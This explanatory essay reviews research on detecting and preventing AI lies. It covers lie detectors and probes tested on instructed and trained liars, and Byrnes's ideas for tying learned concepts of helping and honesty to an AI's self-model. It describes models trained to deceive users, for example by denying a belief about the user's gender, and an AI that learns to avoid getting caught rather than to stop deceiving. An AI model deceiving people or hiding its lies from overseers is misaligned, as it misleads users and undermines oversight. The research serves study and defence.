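### Lies that no prompt asks for

Cooney, Africa and Irving came closer to studying a model's own lies by training models to lie without being prompted to. They first tested four detectors on 31 models instructed to lie, and all four tended to work better on more capable models. Then they trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One version believes that the user is female. When it translates "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine ending and explains why in its written reasoning. When asked directly about the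 user's gender, it reasons that it should deny knowing, and does so.

This reasoning is useful because it shows that the model still believes what it is denying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe the claim, or may repeat the words without believing anything. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier models trained to misbehave in this way and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

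Three of the detectors used activations or the probabilities of the model's answers. Their median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that followed instructions, but between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65 on the trained liars. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had chosen cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

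So a concept of lying taken from instructed lies carried over poorly to lies that training had instilled. Even the trained lies began with instructions, because Cooney and colleagues wrote a prompt describing each secret, collected and edited the model's responses, then trained the model to respond the same way without the prompt. Lies that a system tells for its own reasons may differ even more from instructed lies.

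The information may still be present. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on examples from the same set, the AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten sets. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a similar case in Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers. On questions about hazardous knowledge, only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected the lies. It seems that designers can find their AI's lies if they already have labelled examples of that kind of lie.

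### Putting the AI in Alice's place

Byrnes suggests a way to avoid needing such examples in *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, the last post in a 2024 series about how people represent themselves. He supposes that the AGI ends up with a self-model like most people's, which includes an "Active Self" that seems to do the wanting and deciding. While the AGI watches Alice help Bob, the designers look in its world model for a structure of the form

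X helps Y, where X = Alice and Y = Bob

The designers change X to the Active Self and Y to the supervisor, and make the result trigger positive valence. They would never need to identify an instance of the AI being sincere.

If activations simply added up, the designers could get the replacement for X from a harmless act, such as opening a door:

"I help" = "Alice helps" + "I open the door" − "Alice opens the door"

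For example, suppose a toy network has three units, which represent helping, Alice acting and the AI acting. "Alice helps" is then (1, 1, 0), and the door scenes are (0, 0, 1) for the AI and (0, 1, 0) for Alice. Adding the AI's door scene to "Alice helps" and subtracting Alice's gives (1, 0, 1), the correct pattern for "the AI helps". But if the network has a separate fourth unit for its own helping, the correct pattern is (0, 0, 1, 1), while the same calculation gives (1, 0, 1, 0). The cosine between the two is only 0.5, and the overlap comes entirely from the unit for the AI acting, not from helping.

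The emotion vectors in Claude suggest that a concept learned from others' conduct may not cover the AI's own, since the vectors for the speaker's emotions were nearly perpendicular to those for the other person's. However, the emotions had a similar layout in both sets. Designers might therefore use concepts that are easy to evoke in both cases, such as lifting or getting lost, to learn a mapping from others' conduct to the AI's own, then apply it to helping. This assumes that helping follows the same mapping.

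Even a correct substitution might not be enough. Byrnes describes someone lying in bed who likes the thought of themselves getting up but also likes the feel of the pillow, which isn't a thought about themselves. Either feeling can determine what they do. An AI could also like the thought of itself helping and still be drawn to something else, such as finishing a solar panel. Byrnes warned in 2024 that a lot could go wrong with the substitution, and by January 2026 he had little hope that it would work.

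### Labelling the AI's own acts

The more direct option is to let the AI act and have people label what it does. Byrnes calls this scary because some of the acts could be dangerous and because people can label only the lies they notice, so the AI might learn that getting caught is bad.

Suppose one unit represents deceiving and another represents getting caught. Every lie the designers label gives (1, 1). If 10% of the acts they label as honest are lies they missed, the average for all the acts labelled honest is (0.1, 0). The difference is (0.9, 1), which points slightly more towards getting caught than towards deceiving. Byrnes thinks an AI that wanted both to be honest and not to get caught might be good enough, but he doesn't rely on this.

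A reader proposed a gentler version, in which the AI watches labelled videos of itself. It would learn that it is "AI Joe", and that being honest means acting so that people who watch AI Joe would call him honest. This clearly connects the labels to the AI's own conduct, but people would also call AI Joe honest if he lied well enough to fool them.

### Copying people's instincts

People do seem to acquire desires by watching others. A three-year-old who sees a seven-year-old do something often immediately wants to do the same thing, and adults adopt desires from people they admire. Byrnes therefore suspects that human social instincts contain a solution to the first-person problem, and his main research project is to work out how those instincts operate.

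Children copy bad behaviour too, so an AI with the same instinct would need to admire the right people, and the designers would have to arrange that somehow. Byrnes similarly argues that an AI that wanted to follow human norms would take "Alice shouldn't deceive Bob" as at least weak evidence that it shouldn't deceive Bob either, but the designers would first have to make it want to follow those norms.

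Nobody knows the mechanism well enough to build it, either. Byrnes thinks it depends mainly on small groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Those in the hypothalamus are packed too closely for brain scans to distinguish. Researchers have much better data on rodents, but he believes human social instincts differ from a mouse's in important ways.
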